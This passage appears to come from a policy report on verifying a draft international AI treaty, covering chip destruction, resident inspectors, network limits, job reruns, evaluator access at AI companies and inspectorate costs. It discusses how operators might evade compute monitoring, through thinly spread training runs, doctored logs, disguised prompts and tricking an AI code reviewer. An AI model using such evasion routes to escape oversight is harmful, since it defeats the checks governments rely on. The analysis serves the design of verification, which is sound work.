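The draft would have chips destroyed mainly when they are broken or surplus, or when a state leaves the agreement. A departing state would have to hand over its large groups of chips or make them permanently inoperable within 12 months.

The draft leaves the approved destruction methods to an annex that nobody has written. Chip destruction can easily meet the Convention's test of being "essentially irreversible". The processor in an H100 is a single piece of silicon about 8 square centimetres in area, and once it is broken into fragments, nobody can reconnect its billions of circuits. Breaking it also leaves no toxic liquid like the one Russia and the United States argued over at Maradykovsky.

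Milder methods are less certain to disable a chip permanently. Cutting off its connectors, blowing its internal fuses or stripping the parts that supply its power would leave the processor whole, and a skilled repair shop might get it working again. An annex should therefore require that the processor be broken into pieces before the chip counts as destroyed. If removal from the server were enough, a state could claim credit for destroying chips that still work.

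The memory should be destroyed along with the processor. An H100's memory sits beside the processor in the same package, and two or three companies dominate the supply of this type of memory. Removing it intact would be difficult, but its scarcity gives people a reason to try. Crushing the whole package destroys both parts.

The circuit board underneath is less sensitive but still worth destroying. A chip module can fail because of its board or its processor, so a repairer with one module of each kind might make a working module out of the two broken ones. This is the best reason for the draft's rule that broken chips count as working until someone has certified their destruction.

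The draft bans salvage from scrapped chips unless the technical body allows it. A strict ban makes sense for processors, memory and boards. If the technical body extended the ban to everything else in a server, such as fans, steel cases and ordinary power supplies, this would waste useful equipment and give owners another reason not to report old machines. Recovering copper and gold from the crushed remains would do no harm. Owners would also want to keep or wipe the storage drives, which may hold private data or entire AI models.

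### A destruction line, step by step

A chip destruction line could follow the same order of steps as a chemical weapons destruction plant. When servers arrive, inspectors check the seals and compare the delivery with the transfer notice. They then scan every chip's number. Scanning a sample would be enough in a warehouse, where inspectors can come back, but this is their last chance to identify the chips before they are destroyed.

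Inspectors cannot switch on a broken chip to verify its identity. A state could therefore keep a working chip by reporting it as broken and handing in a dead one with the working chip's number on it. Researchers hope to identify chips by tiny variations left by manufacturing, but *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reports that the security and feasibility of this method need more research. In the meantime, inspectors could X-ray chips that do not respond, or cut some open to confirm that they contain the right processor.

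Few enough chips should break for inspectors to oversee their destruction. Avellar and Grunewald cite a study of 1,056 Nvidia chips at an American supercomputing centre, where staff replaced about 0.45 percent a year. At that rate, a group of 10,000 chips would need 45 replacements a year. If a state reported that 500 had broken in a year, inspectors would have good reason to ask why.

Next, workers take the chips out of the servers. Theft is easiest at this point, since one module fits in a bag and is worth more than many workers earn in several months. Inspectors should see each module go into a numbered bin and each bin go into the crusher. A screen under the crusher can hold back anything larger than a few millimetres, so that no processor gets through whole, and inspectors can sift the residue to check. Weighing the residue would add little, because scales accurate to 0.5 percent could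 fail to reveal that 50 modules were missing from a batch of 10,000.

The certificate should list every destroyed chip by number, with the date and method of destruction, and both the operator and the inspectors should sign it. The technical body would keep a record of the cancelled numbers. If a chip with one of these numbers later turned up in a data centre, the certificate would be false, and inspectors would know which day's records to examine. Inspectors at the chemical plants could not trace nerve agent this way, because one litre is hard to tell from another.

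Inspectors have to be present whenever the line is running because, as at the chemical plants, what has been destroyed can't be recounted afterwards. Whether they have to stay on site permanently depends on how much work there is. Suppose a line destroys 500 chips an hour. At a failure rate of 0.45 percent a year, about 91,000 of the world's 20.2 million chips would break each year, and the line could destroy them in 23 eight-hour days. Broken chips can be stored safely under seal, so operators could let them accumulate and run the line for a few days at a time while inspectors visited.

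Retired chips would change this. If owners replaced their chips every five years and had to destroy the old ones, about 4 million would need destroying each year. A single destruction line would have to run almost day and night all year to keep up. Visiting teams might still suit the work if it were spread over several countries, but a large central plant would need resident inspectors.

### One batch of 10,000

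Suppose a company sends 1,250 servers for destruction, each of which should hold eight H100s. The seals are intact and the number of servers is right. When the inspectors scan the chips, they get these results:

| | Chips |
|---|---|
| Numbers on the register | 10,000 |
| Modules in the servers | 9,998 |
| Modules whose number is on the register | 9,995 |
| Modules whose number is not on the register | 3 |
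| Registered numbers with no module | 5 |

If five chips are missing and three others have been put in their place, an inspector who only counts the chips would think that two are missing. An inspector who also checks serial numbers would find all five missing and identify the three substitutes.

The inspectors would probably look for clerical errors first. Suppose one of the three unexpected modules is on the register with two digits swapped, and repair records show that the other two are spares that technicians fitted after the original chips failed. At the failure rate cited above, technicians would replace about 11 chips in a group of this size in the 90 days between register updates, and they could easily forget to record a couple.

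The two failed originals are still in the company's repair room. Under the draft they count as working chips, so the inspectors have them brought over and added to the batch. The line has now received exactly 10,000 modules, but two of them are spares that were never part of the batch, so two registered chips are still missing. A certificate giving only the total would not show this.

The inspectors can narrow the search by finding the empty server positions and checking who worked on those machines. They should also find out where the spares came from, in case another site's register still lists them. If they find nothing, the certificate should cover only the chips the line destroyed, and the two missing numbers should stay open on the register.

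Two H100s are worth about $62,000 and would need 16 years to reach the training limit, so a thief on the staff is a much more likely explanation than a secret government project. One such loss should not cause a diplomatic crisis, but the technical body would have to add up the losses from every batch. After nine batches like this one, 18 chips would be missing, more than the draft lets anyone keep together unmonitored. After 100 batches, the total would be 200, enough to reach the limit in about two months.

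## Constant oversight of data centres allowed to operate

An inspector in a working data centre can count the chips and read their serial numbers, but cannot tell by looking whether the operator is using them to answer customers' questions or to train a forbidden model. Cheating at the chemical plants required moving a shell or some agent to where it did not belong, whereas a data centre's operator can break the agreement while the chips stay in their racks, under seal and on camera.

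Inspection of a working data centre also has no natural end. OPCW inspectors left each destruction plant when the last weapon was gone, but a data centre with permission to operate takes in new lawful work every day. Scher and colleagues think their agreement might have to last for decades. Nuclear power stations are a closer precedent for inspection of this length. According to *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026), the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has kept full-time resident inspectors at every American plant since 1978. But those inspectors work for the US government, which therefore has little reason to fear that they are spies.

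Under the draft agreement, owners could keep running existing AI models, which engineers call inference, and could train small new ones. A large site could reach the draft's training limit of 10²⁴ operations with a tiny part of its capacity. The table uses the draft's assumptions about the speed of an H100:

| H100s at the site | Time to reach the limit using every chip | Share of the site's yearly chip time |
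|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 12 days | 3.2% |
| 10,000 | 28 hours | 0.32% |
| 100,000 | 3 hours | 0.03% |

An operator could also spread the work thinly. A site with 10,000 chips has about 1,250 servers, and four of them, or 0.32 percent, could finish the run in a year. Inspectors could therefore account for 99.5 percent of the site's computing and still miss the run. In a batch of 1,000 chemical shells, a gap of 0.32 percent would have been about three shells, but at this site it would be enough for the entire violation.

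### What inspectors could check by eye

Resident inspectors would be most useful for checking the hardware. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) describes continuous monitoring as an option beyond periodic inspections, with inspectors at a site at all times to catch violations such as hardware tampering. They could compare chip numbers with the declared inventory and look for signs that someone had opened or altered a chip. At the failure rate cited earlier, a site with 10,000 chips would replace fewer than one a week, so an inspector could watch every replacement.

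Watching the exits would be harder. Scher and colleagues cite the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, which provided for 13 years of inspections at former missile factories. Inspectors could watch the perimeter and the gates, an arrangement called portal monitoring. They could weigh, and in some cases X-ray, departing vehicles large enough to carry a relevant missile, but could not go inside the factory. This suited missiles because they are too large to carry out by hand, whereas a chip module fits in a rucksack. A trained model is even easier to remove, since its weights (the numbers that store what it has learned) can be copied to a pocket-sized drive or sent through a network cable. Inspectors would have to search people as well as lorries, and monitor every outgoing cable.

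Cameras could cover the aisles and doors when inspectors were elsewhere. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, already collects data from more than 1,400 surveillance cameras and 400 other sensors, and has over 23,000 seals in place. Scher and Thiergart want cameras mainly to keep declared chips from leaving. Existing equipment is enough for that modest aim, while most of the other methods in their study need years of development.

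The draft also asks states to avoid putting AI chips in the same buildings as unrelated computers, because mixed buildings are harder to monitor. Scher and colleagues admit that separating them may not be worth the trouble, since owners commonly mix them today.

### Measuring power and network traffic

A power meter can show that a hall has restarted, but it is much less useful once the hall is running lawfully. A large training run draws heavy, steady power for weeks, but a climate simulation can too. Ansari found no published study of how often power readings would lead inspectors to mistake other work for AI training.

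Even a large training run can be a small part of a site's electricity use. Training BLOOM, an open language model from 2022, used about 3,600 kilowatt-hours a day and took a little over half the draft's limit of 10²⁴ operations. A hall whose 10,000 H100s draw 7 megawatts uses 168,000 kilowatt-hours a day. A run like BLOOM's would account for about 2 percent of that, and an operator could hide it by slightly reducing other work.

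Software can classify computing jobs by combining power readings with measurements of network traffic and memory use. Ansari reports that such classifiers identified AI training with 95 percent accuracy across ten model designs. Nobody has systematically tested them against an operator who disguises the work. If a classifier misjudged 5 percent of jobs at a site running 1,250 lawful jobs a day, inspectors would have about 62 false alarms to investigate daily.

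Limiting the network looks more promising than monitoring it. When many chips train one model together, they must constantly exchange corrections to it, called gradients, over very fast connections. Chips used to answer questions in text need to send out far less data. Scher and Thiergart therefore suggest dividing a data centre into groups of, for example, 128 chips, with fast connections inside each group and only a slow one to the outside. They think this would need minor changes to existing technology and no access to anyone's code. The arrangement also suits resident inspectors, who can trace the cables by eye.

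The groups would have to be smaller than that under the draft's limit. A group of 128 H100s could reach 10²⁴ operations in about 91 days without sending any gradients outside the group. A group of 16 would need two years. Small groups could run many existing models, but probably not the largest, which need the combined memory of more chips.

Engineers are also learning to train models over slow connections. According to Ansari, start-ups have trained models with up to 10 billion parameters (a measure of a model's size) using computers on different continents, linked at ordinary internet speeds. In one project, INTELLECT-1, the computers synchronised only once every 38 minutes. The draft would restrict further research into these methods, but operators could still use the ones already published.

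### Running the declared work again

Inspectors could also audit computing time much as an accountant audits spending. The operator would record every job, and inspectors would rerun some of them elsewhere to check whether the results match. Scher and Thiergart call the wider method compute accounting. It is meant to show that any unexplained chip time is too little for a violation.

Random checks could catch a hidden run with little computing power. A run at the draft's limit takes about 1,460 server-days, where a server-day is one day's work by a server with eight H100s. Suppose a site has 1,250 servers, and each day inspectors pick three at random and repeat all the work those servers did the day before. Over the whole run, they would have about a 97 percent chance of repeating at least one day of hidden work. They would need a computer only about as powerful as three of the site's servers.

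If the operator used four servers for a year, the checks would expose the run after about three and a half months on average. If the operator used the whole hall, the first check would find the run, but training would take only 28 hours, and someone could copy the model out of the building before inspectors had repeated any of the work. Random checks therefore work best alongside network limits that make a fast run impossible.

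This calculation assumes that repeating a job always exposes a false record, which is optimistic. An operator could record a lawful job as taking all day, finish it by noon and use the afternoon for something else. Inspectors would catch this only if they compared running times as well as results and had records that the operator could not rewrite. Wasil and colleagues list doctored logs as a way to evade data centre inspections, and they think that detecting unauthorised training at all would probably require chips that keep activity logs. H100s already count their own operations, but Ansari considers these counters a weak safeguard because Nvidia designed them to find faults, not to resist a dishonest owner.

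The operator has to trust that the inspectors' computer will not leak the model, and the inspectors have to trust that the operator has not rigged it. Scher and Thiergart call such mutually trusted equipment "a tall order".

### Approving training runs on site

Under the draft, a state must report any training run between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations to the Coalition Technical Body before it starts, and include all the training code, all the training data and an estimate of the computing needed. Inspectors representing the United States and China must both be present at the site and approve the run in writing. Either can refuse or demand changes. They also check that the code uses only techniques on an approved list.

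Supervision continues after approval. The technical body can ask for saved copies of the model during training and order a pause if the model shows worrying abilities. It can also approve small changes to the procedure in advance, so that engineers do not have to restart the process for each one.

The draft's rule gives inspectors more power than they had at the chemical plants, where they checked that a plant followed its agreed plan but did not have to approve each batch of shells. It would also apply to quite small jobs. Sixteen H100s would take about a week to reach 10²² operations, but 10,000 would take about 17 minutes. At a large site, reading the code could easily take longer than the training. The technical body could reduce some of this delay by presuming approval for activities it considers safe, such as medical technology and self-driving vehicles.

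The choice of inspectors is a more serious difficulty. OPCW inspectors worked for the organisation, but the data-centre inspectors would represent the two main rivals, the United States and China. That might reassure both governments, since each would have its own people on site. It would also let one official from a rival government block a company's lawful work, and Article IV of the draft sets no deadline for a decision and requires no reason. When the United States and Russia held up each other's documents during the Maradykovsky dispute, the Russian plant kept working, but a similar delay under the draft would prevent training from starting. A company in a third country would also need approval from both governments.

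Approval on paper would not prove that the operator later ran the approved code. Inspectors would still have to repeat part of the run or compare the saved copies with the approved procedure.

### When ordinary use becomes the problem

The draft concentrates on training because Scher and colleagues judged in August 2025 that it was not obvious existing models could do much to advance superintelligence just by running. They warned that monitoring would get harder if this changed. By June 2026, Scher expected AI systems to be doing a substantial share, perhaps all, of AI research when any agreement took effect.

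A data centre could run an approved model, on approved chips with slow connections, and use it to design a better successor. Inspectors could then no longer rely on the line between lawful inference and forbidden training. To detect such work, they would have to know what users were asking the model to do.

Scher proposes software that screens every prompt, every answer and every use of outside tools for prohibited research. Many AI companies already screen for other kinds of misuse, so adding another category would be fairly easy. Proving to an outsider that the screening covers every conversation would be much harder. Users might also disguise a research question as something harmless. And running a model takes relatively few chips, so even perfect screening at the declared sites would miss a small hidden one.

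### Could inspectors do this now?

Ansari rates physical inspection as "currently deployable" but says it is labour-intensive and cannot provide continuous monitoring. If continuous monitoring means keeping people on site, the chemical record contradicts this, since the OPCW kept inspectors at destruction plants for 26 years. The claim is more plausible for computation, because even constant presence in a data hall would not let an inspector see what the chips are doing.

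Ansari also summarises a framework by Brundage and colleagues with four levels of assurance for AI audits. The highest level includes short-notice inspections, taking sample hardware apart, and continuous monitoring designed to detect active deception. Brundage and colleagues conclude that this level is "not yet technically and organizationally feasible". A treaty between rivals would need something close to it, because each government would have to assume the other might try to deceive its inspectors.

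Koopmanschap and Barten are more optimistic. They expect a combination of resident inspectors, cameras, measurements, chip-based controls and repeated jobs to be enough at declared sites. Their confidence rests on the option of cutting a site's power, as a last resort, if inspectors cannot tell what it is doing.

This argument shows that governments could stop a declared site, but not that they could safely let it run. Switching off a large data centre would cut off its customers, so inspectors would be under pressure to accept doubtful evidence. The draft also lets the United States and China each veto the technical body's decisions, so either could apparently block an order to shut down its own site. Koopmanschap and Barten do not analyse sovereignty or how the two countries would check each other.

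Better chips might eventually narrow the disagreement. Scher and Thiergart describe a secure processor that would sit beside each AI chip and could, for example, compare the chip's memory with the job the operator had declared. They think engineers could design and test one version in under two years and then fit it to existing chips. Scher and colleagues expect chip-based controls that could withstand a competent government to take two to five years. Until then, they think declared chips will probably have to be either monitored continuously on site or switched off.

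### Assessors inside AI companies

The AI company Anthropic recently began letting outside assessors work inside its offices, which is the nearest existing practice to having a resident inspector at an AI site. No treaty requires this, and the assessors mainly study models and safety practices rather than count chips.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that the company had started giving employee-like access to a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models. The team has six people, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). According to a Ukrainian news report by Сизов, *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (2026), they have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk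 assessors. Anthropic compares the arrangement to the resident examiners that regulators place in the largest banks.

METR's staff can talk to employees more freely than OPCW inspectors could. Under the model agreement for chemical plants, inspectors could communicate with plant workers only through the state's representative. Anthropic encourages its employees to share information with the METR team as they would with colleagues, so an engineer worried about an unusual training run can mention it informally. Such conversations could reveal things that a power meter would not, but they depend on a level of trust that a Chinese inspector in California, or an American one in Beijing, could not expect.

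METR can publish its findings, and Anthropic cannot veto them. The company can require METR to remove material in narrow categories set in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged advice and details of how its models are built. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a removal was justified, as long as it does not reveal what was removed. Inspectors at chemical plants could similarly record comments on a refusal, but those comments went into confidential reports.

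OpenAI also invites outsiders to assess its models. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) described outside assessments as a way to check the company's safety claims and guard against blind spots. When METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June, OpenAI gave it access through a software interface to the finished model and to a "railfree" version, presumably one without the usual safeguards. METR could also read the model's raw chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering. But METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the published text. This kind of access lets an assessor test a model but not see what else the company's chips are doing.

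These arrangements depend on the companies' goodwill. Anthropic has signed an accord at the White House in which companies pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators, but a pledge is much weaker than the legal right of access that OPCW inspectors had. The funding is also a weak point. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic pays the consulting firm Accenture to embed evaluators, while saying that pooled or government funding would be better. Possessor states also paid towards their own inspections, but the money went to the OPCW, which employed the inspectors and chose where to send them.

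Scher would put full-time auditors from the treaty's inspectorate inside the organisations most likely to do prohibited research, where they could look for work that never reaches a large data centre. Scher cites an estimate that engineers developed about half of the innovations in two leading models using less computing power than eight H100s provide, which is below the draft's threshold for monitoring chips.

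### Trade secrets and spies

Chemical plants had secrets too, but the weapons under inspection were mostly old designs that the owner was about to destroy, and escorts could keep inspectors away from everything else on the base. In a data centre, inspectors may need to examine the models, training data and code, which are what a rival would most like to steal. A treaty inspector would need information about computing and training, which Anthropic gives as an example of what it considers too commercially sensitive to publish.

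Like the facility agreements for chemical plants, the draft protects secrets by controlling what leaves the site. Inspectors may not remove data or storage devices, and the site supervises and records their access to training data.

These rules cannot stop an inspector from remembering what they read. Scher notes that valuable ideas about AI algorithms are often small and hard to secure. An expert who spends a morning reading a rival's training code may be able to learn such ideas without copying any of it. The approved list of techniques would reduce this risk, because a run that used only listed techniques would contain fewer new ideas worth stealing.

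Another approach is to limit what inspectors learn. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) describes a proposal to send coded challenges to randomly chosen chips. If a chip does not answer in time, it may be busy with an unreported training run. The auditor learns whether the chip is in use, but nothing about the work. This would be a good test of chips that are supposed to be idle, but it could not distinguish lawful from unlawful work on a busy chip.

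Scher suggests having an AI system read the code and report only apparent violations to the human inspectors. The company's secrets would stay inside the building, but both governments would have to trust the AI system. The company might try to trick it, and the inspectors would need proof that it had seen all the code.

Monitoring equipment could also be used for spying, since a device that measures traffic on a cable might copy it too. At chemical plants, the host's own staff installed the OPCW's instruments while inspectors watched. A data centre could add a safeguard in which inspectors bring two identical devices, and the host chooses one to take apart and installs the other.

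The inspectorate itself would attract thieves, because it would hold information from many competing companies. METR reported two security incidents in 2026. In one, attackers stole a key that gave access to public AI models, and in the other they systematically probed its public systems. METR believes they obtained nothing sensitive, but an organisation holding the secrets of both American and Chinese laboratories would face much more determined attackers.

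Military and intelligence sites are the hardest to open to inspectors. Article VII of the draft lets sensitive sites give foreign inspectors less physical access and use more automatic monitoring. Scher and colleagues recognise that other members might find this unfair. The concession may be necessary to get an agreement, but it would relax inspection where a government could most easily hide a forbidden project. The Chemical Weapons Convention did not exempt declared stockpiles on military bases from inspection. One compromise would be to keep foreign inspectors away from the software at these sites but let them count the chips and trace the cables. They would learn little about the work, but could still check that the chips were in groups too small to train a large model quickly.

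## Staff and money for resident inspectors at chip sites

Keeping one inspector on duty in a data hall around the clock takes 8,760 hours of work a year. An employee with ordinary holidays and sick leave works about 1,700 hours, so one post needs about five people (8,760 ÷ 1,700 = 5.2), before counting travel or training. The United States and China would probably each want an inspector in the hall, which would take about ten people.

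OPCW figures for chemical weapons destruction plants give nearly the same number. The OPCW averaged 995 inspector-days per plant in 2009 and had budgeted for about 100 days on site per inspector in 1997, so each plant needed about ten inspectors on the payroll. The match is partly a coincidence, because many of the plants ran for only part of the year. A data centre runs all year, so keeping five inspectors on site at all times would take 18 people at 100 days each.

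### From one site to 500

The estimate is a single line of arithmetic:

sites × inspector-days per site ÷ 100 × cost per inspector = cost per year

For the last input, CNAS's *Preventing AI Chip Smuggling to China* (2023), a working paper from a Washington think tank, assumes $300,000 per government employee, including overheads. That seems about right. CSIS's *Mismatch of Strategy and Budgets in AI Chip Export Controls* reports that the Bureau of Industry and Security, which enforces American export controls, has fewer than 600 employees and a budget of just under $200 million a year. That is roughly $330,000 per employee.

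The table uses 995 inspector-days for a site with resident inspectors and 50 for a site that inspectors only visit, as at the chemical depots.

| Case | Inspector-days a year | Multiple of all OPCW inspection in 2009 | Inspectors employed | Cost a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 sites, residents | 19,900 | 1.1 | 199 | $60 million |
| 100 sites, residents | 99,500 | 5.4 | 995 | $300 million |
| 500 sites, residents | 497,500 | 27 | 4,975 | $1.5 billion |
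| 20 sites, visits | 1,000 | 0.05 | 10 | $3 million |
| 100 sites, visits | 5,000 | 0.3 | 50 | $15 million |
| 500 sites, visits | 25,000 | 1.4 | 250 | $75 million |
| 100 with residents, 400 with visits | 119,500 | 6.5 | 1,195 | $360 million |

Visits cost a twentieth as much, but they work better for checking stored chips than chips in use. The mixed case in the last row would put resident inspectors at the largest operating sites and rely on instruments and visits at the rest.

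These sums pay for inspectors, not a whole organisation. In 2009 the OPCW spent two and a half times as much in total as it did on its inspection programme. At that ratio, 100 resident sites would need an organisation costing about $750 million a year, though the $300,000 figure already includes some overheads.

### How many sites there are

The three cases are based on counts by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI computing. Its *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* began with 13 large American data centres, which held about 15 percent of the world's AI computing power. By 16 September 2026, its *AI data centers* covered 86 sites with an estimated 44 percent. Epoch AI says another of its datasets lists more than 500 large computing clusters.

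None of these cases would cover every chip unless owners moved many of them. Putting the 20.2 million chips in the estimate cited earlier in just 20 sites would mean about a million at each. Only two sites in Epoch AI's *Data centers* are that large. Colossus 2 in Memphis has computing power equal to 1.475 million H100s, and OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, has the equivalent of 1.019 million. With 100 sites the average would be about 200,000 chips, and with 500 it would be about 40,000.

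Leaving the chips where they are would cost far more. Suppose inspectors live at the 86 largest sites, and the 56 percent of the 20.2 million chips held elsewhere sit in halls of 10,000. That adds about 1,100 sites, which would need some 11,000 more inspectors and $3.4 billion a year. Article V of the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues forbids a state from spreading its chips over so many sites that monitoring becomes infeasible, and lets the technical body order it to use fewer sites.

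Belfield would restrict inspections to the largest clusters, partly to protect trade secrets. This would keep inspection costs low, but the draft's training limit is so low that a cluster of a few hundred chips could reach it in weeks. An agreement with a much higher limit could use Belfield's approach more safely.

Concentrating chips in giant sites also saves labour only up to a point. CNAS guesses that about 5 percent of heavily used data-centre chips fail each year, roughly ten times the rate at the supercomputing centre mentioned earlier. At that rate, Colossus 2 would need about 200 replacements a day if it consisted entirely of H100s. Checking them at ten minutes each would take 34 hours of work a day, or about seven full-time employees. At the supercomputing centre's failure rate, it would take three hours a day.

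### Beside the price of a data centre

Ten resident inspectors at a site would cost about $3 million a year. Tech Jacks Solutions, a technology website, cites Epoch AI for a figure of $35 billion for the data centre that Amazon runs for Anthropic at New Carlisle. Ten inspectors there would cost less than 0.01% of that each year.

Resident inspectors cost more relative to the chips at smaller sites. The chips in a hall of 10,000 H100s cost about $310 million, and the inspectors would cost about 1 percent of that every year. For 1,000 H100s the figure is nearly 10 percent. A group just over the draft's threshold of 16 costs about $500,000, and a year of resident inspection would cost six times as much. No owner would pay that to keep such a group running, so owners would move their chips to larger sites or hide them.

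Lost operating time could easily cost more than the inspectors. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) estimates that a year's delay costs a 100-megawatt American data centre more than $500 million, or about $1.4 million a day. If a stoppage costs about as much per day as a delayed opening, two or three lost days would cost as much as a year of inspections. Owners therefore have more reason to resist slow approvals and long shutdowns than the presence of a few inspectors.

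### Which input matters most

The only main input that has been measured is the OPCW's count of 995 inspector-days, which comes from chemical weapons destruction. Nobody has yet measured how many inspector-days a data centre needs. The 100 days on site per inspector was a planned figure, although the 2009 figures imply a similar number if the OPCW still had about 200 inspectors. The $300,000 is an estimate from CNAS, and the number of sites is a guess guided by Epoch's counts.

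The next table changes one input at a time and leaves the others as they were in the case of 100 resident sites.

| Input | Base value | Range | Cost a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of sites | 100 | 20 to 500 | $60 million to $1.5 billion |
| Employees per site | 10 | 5 to 30 | $150 million to $900 million |
| Cost per employee | $300,000 | $200,000 to $600,000 | $200 million to $600 million |

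Five employees would fill one post if they lived nearby. The high figure is the number of American inspectors who lived beside the Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk under the 1987 missile treaty, according to *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?* (Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, 2026). It does not include relief staff.

The number of sites affects the total most, changing it by a factor of 25 within this range, and the range could be wider. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that enforcement becomes more expensive as the computing needed for a violation falls, because more owners can then commit one. The choice between residents and visits changes the total by a factor of 20. Governments can make that choice themselves, but they have less control over how few chips a dangerous model will need.

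### Earlier estimates

Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, compared inspecting AI chips with the work of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). The IAEA carried out about 2,900 inspections a year in 2019 and 2020, while estimates of the number of large data centres ranged from 100 to 1,000. Baker concluded that chip inspections would cost less than nuclear ones or roughly the same, which he defined as less than ten times as much. He imagined inspectors testing a random sample of chips fitted with verification devices that engineers had yet to develop, so his estimate does not cover resident inspectors.

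Baker's estimate of lost working time is the easiest part to update. For a 90 percent chance of catching a violation, inspectors must examine about this many chips a year:

2.3 × all chips ÷ chips used in the violation

Baker assumed that a violation would need 10,000 chips for a year, so inspectors would examine 0.023 percent of all chips. If each examination put 100 chips out of use for a day, the loss would be 0.006 percent of the chips' working time. On the pessimistic assumption that AI chips produced the entire world's output, the world economy would also lose 0.006 percent. Baker put the equivalent loss from nuclear inspections at 0.002 percent. He called these approximations "extremely rough".

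Just 32 H100s could reach the draft's limit in a year, about 1/300 of the number Baker assumed. Inspectors would therefore have to examine about 7 percent of all chips each year (1.45 million out of 20.2 million), and the lost working time would rise to 2 percent. Rerunning recorded jobs on a separate computer would avoid most of that loss, because the site's own chips could keep working.

The 2023 CNAS paper has the most detailed budget, but for a much easier task. American officials would pick exported chips at random from a register, and owners would post them to one of 30 US commercial offices abroad. Staff there would check each chip's identity, look for tampering and return it within a day or two. The programme would cost about $11 million a year, including $9.9 million for 33 employees. CNAS quotes $10 million to $12 million for a programme able to check 30,000 chips a year, but checking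 that many at its figure of $200 each would bring the total to nearly $17 million.

The scheme costs little because it checks only where chips are, not what they are doing, and aims to detect losses of 10,000 chips or more. Two years later, CNAS's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025) judged manual checks insufficient because smugglers could easily fool them. It favored software that estimates a chip's location from how long its signals take to reach known servers.

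*A Financial Primer on a New International AI Organization* (Curl, 2024) suggests a budget of $50 million to $500 million a year for a body that enforces AI standards, based on the budgets of 20 existing international bodies. The estimates for 20 and 100 resident sites fall within that range, but the estimate for 500 is three times its upper end. *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (AI Frontiers, 2026) proposes putting American and Chinese inspectors inside each other's AI companies and data centres. It suggests that the cost could be low but gives no figure.

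### People would run out before money

An inspectorate for 100 resident sites would need about 1,000 inspectors. The OPCW now has about 100, according to Andersson Sundén and colleagues. It took on 29 people in 2009, and at that rate recruiting 1,000 would take 34 years. A well-funded organisation could recruit faster, but not within the 120 days that the draft allows for gathering chips into declared sites. The OPCW's training course alone took 13 weeks, or 91 days. Governments would have to lend staff at first, or the inspectorate would have to begin with the largest sites.

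The OPCW's seven-year limit on employment would make this worse. With 1,000 inspectors, the limit would force out about 143 a year, five times the 2009 intake. Andersson Sundén and colleagues list the resulting brain drain among the lessons for an AI body. They also expect AI inspection procedures to need continual revision because AI capabilities change every 6 to 24 months. Experienced staff would therefore need regular retraining too.

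Pay is a harder problem. Andersson Sundén and colleagues put the salaries of OPCW and IAEA inspectors at $80,000 to $130,000, while senior machine-learning engineers at leading AI companies may earn $500,000 to $3 million. A good data-centre technician can count chips, trace cables and watch repairs, but some inspectors would need to be engineers who can read the training code. If one inspector in five cost $1 million a year, the bill for 100 sites would rise from $300 million to about $440 million. Governments could afford that, but they might find it harder to justify paying an international inspector several times as much as the head of the organisation.

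The need for trust further limits who can serve as an inspector. Under the draft's rule on approving training runs, a neutral expert could not replace the American or the Chinese inspector. Each government would have to find people who understand the code, will live near a rival's data centre, and are acceptable to a host that may suspect them of spying. In the treaties that Andersson Sundén and colleagues studied, two-party agreements nearly always used the parties' own inspectors, while 47 percent of multilateral ones used inspectors from an institution. They recommend a new international inspectorate for AI, which could recruit from many more countries.

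Cameras could replace some posts, for example at the gates, where Scher and Thiergart propose that both sides watch the site's existing cameras. Replacing one round-the-clock post at each site would save about five people per site, or about $150 million a year across 100 sites. Code readers would remain the scarcest staff, because gate cameras would not reduce the need for them.

### Who should pay

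The draft would fund the inspectorate through compulsory contributions from members of its executive council, which at first would be only the United States and China. If they split the $300 million equally, each would pay $150 million a year, about three quarters of the Bureau of Industry and Security's budget. Countries outside the council would pay nothing.

This avoids the OPCW's trouble collecting inspection bills from possessor states, but it leaves the inspectors dependent on two governments. The council adopts the budget by consensus, so either member could apparently cut off the inspectorate's funding by refusing to agree. Curl warns that an AI body will have to make decisions that upset its members, and wants it to have a reliable income so that it can survive their objections. Compulsory contributions normally help with that, but they help much less when there are only two contributors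 and each has a veto.

If the inspected owners paid instead, the $300 million would come to about $15 per chip a year across 20.2 million chips, which is trivial next to the price of an H100. But Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute* found that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. At that share, these five American companies would pay about $213 million. China would therefore have good reason to prefer charging owners, while the United States would have good reason to prefer equal contributions.

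A fee per site would follow the costs more closely, since the number of sites determines how many inspectors are needed. A fee of $3 million would also encourage owners to close small sites and move their chips to larger ones. As a precedent for matching fees to the thing regulated, Curl cites the International Maritime Organization, which bases its members' contributions on the tonnage of their merchant fleets. However, a fee per site would give owners of small sites another reason not to declare them, so governments might have to pay for those sites themselves.

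Audit fees of the kind Curl suggests, about $200,000 from each of some 45 companies, would raise only $9 million, or 3 percent of the cost of keeping resident inspectors at 100 sites. Site fees could raise much more, but the inspectorate should collect them in advance, because an AI company can go bankrupt and inspectors would still have to guard its chips.
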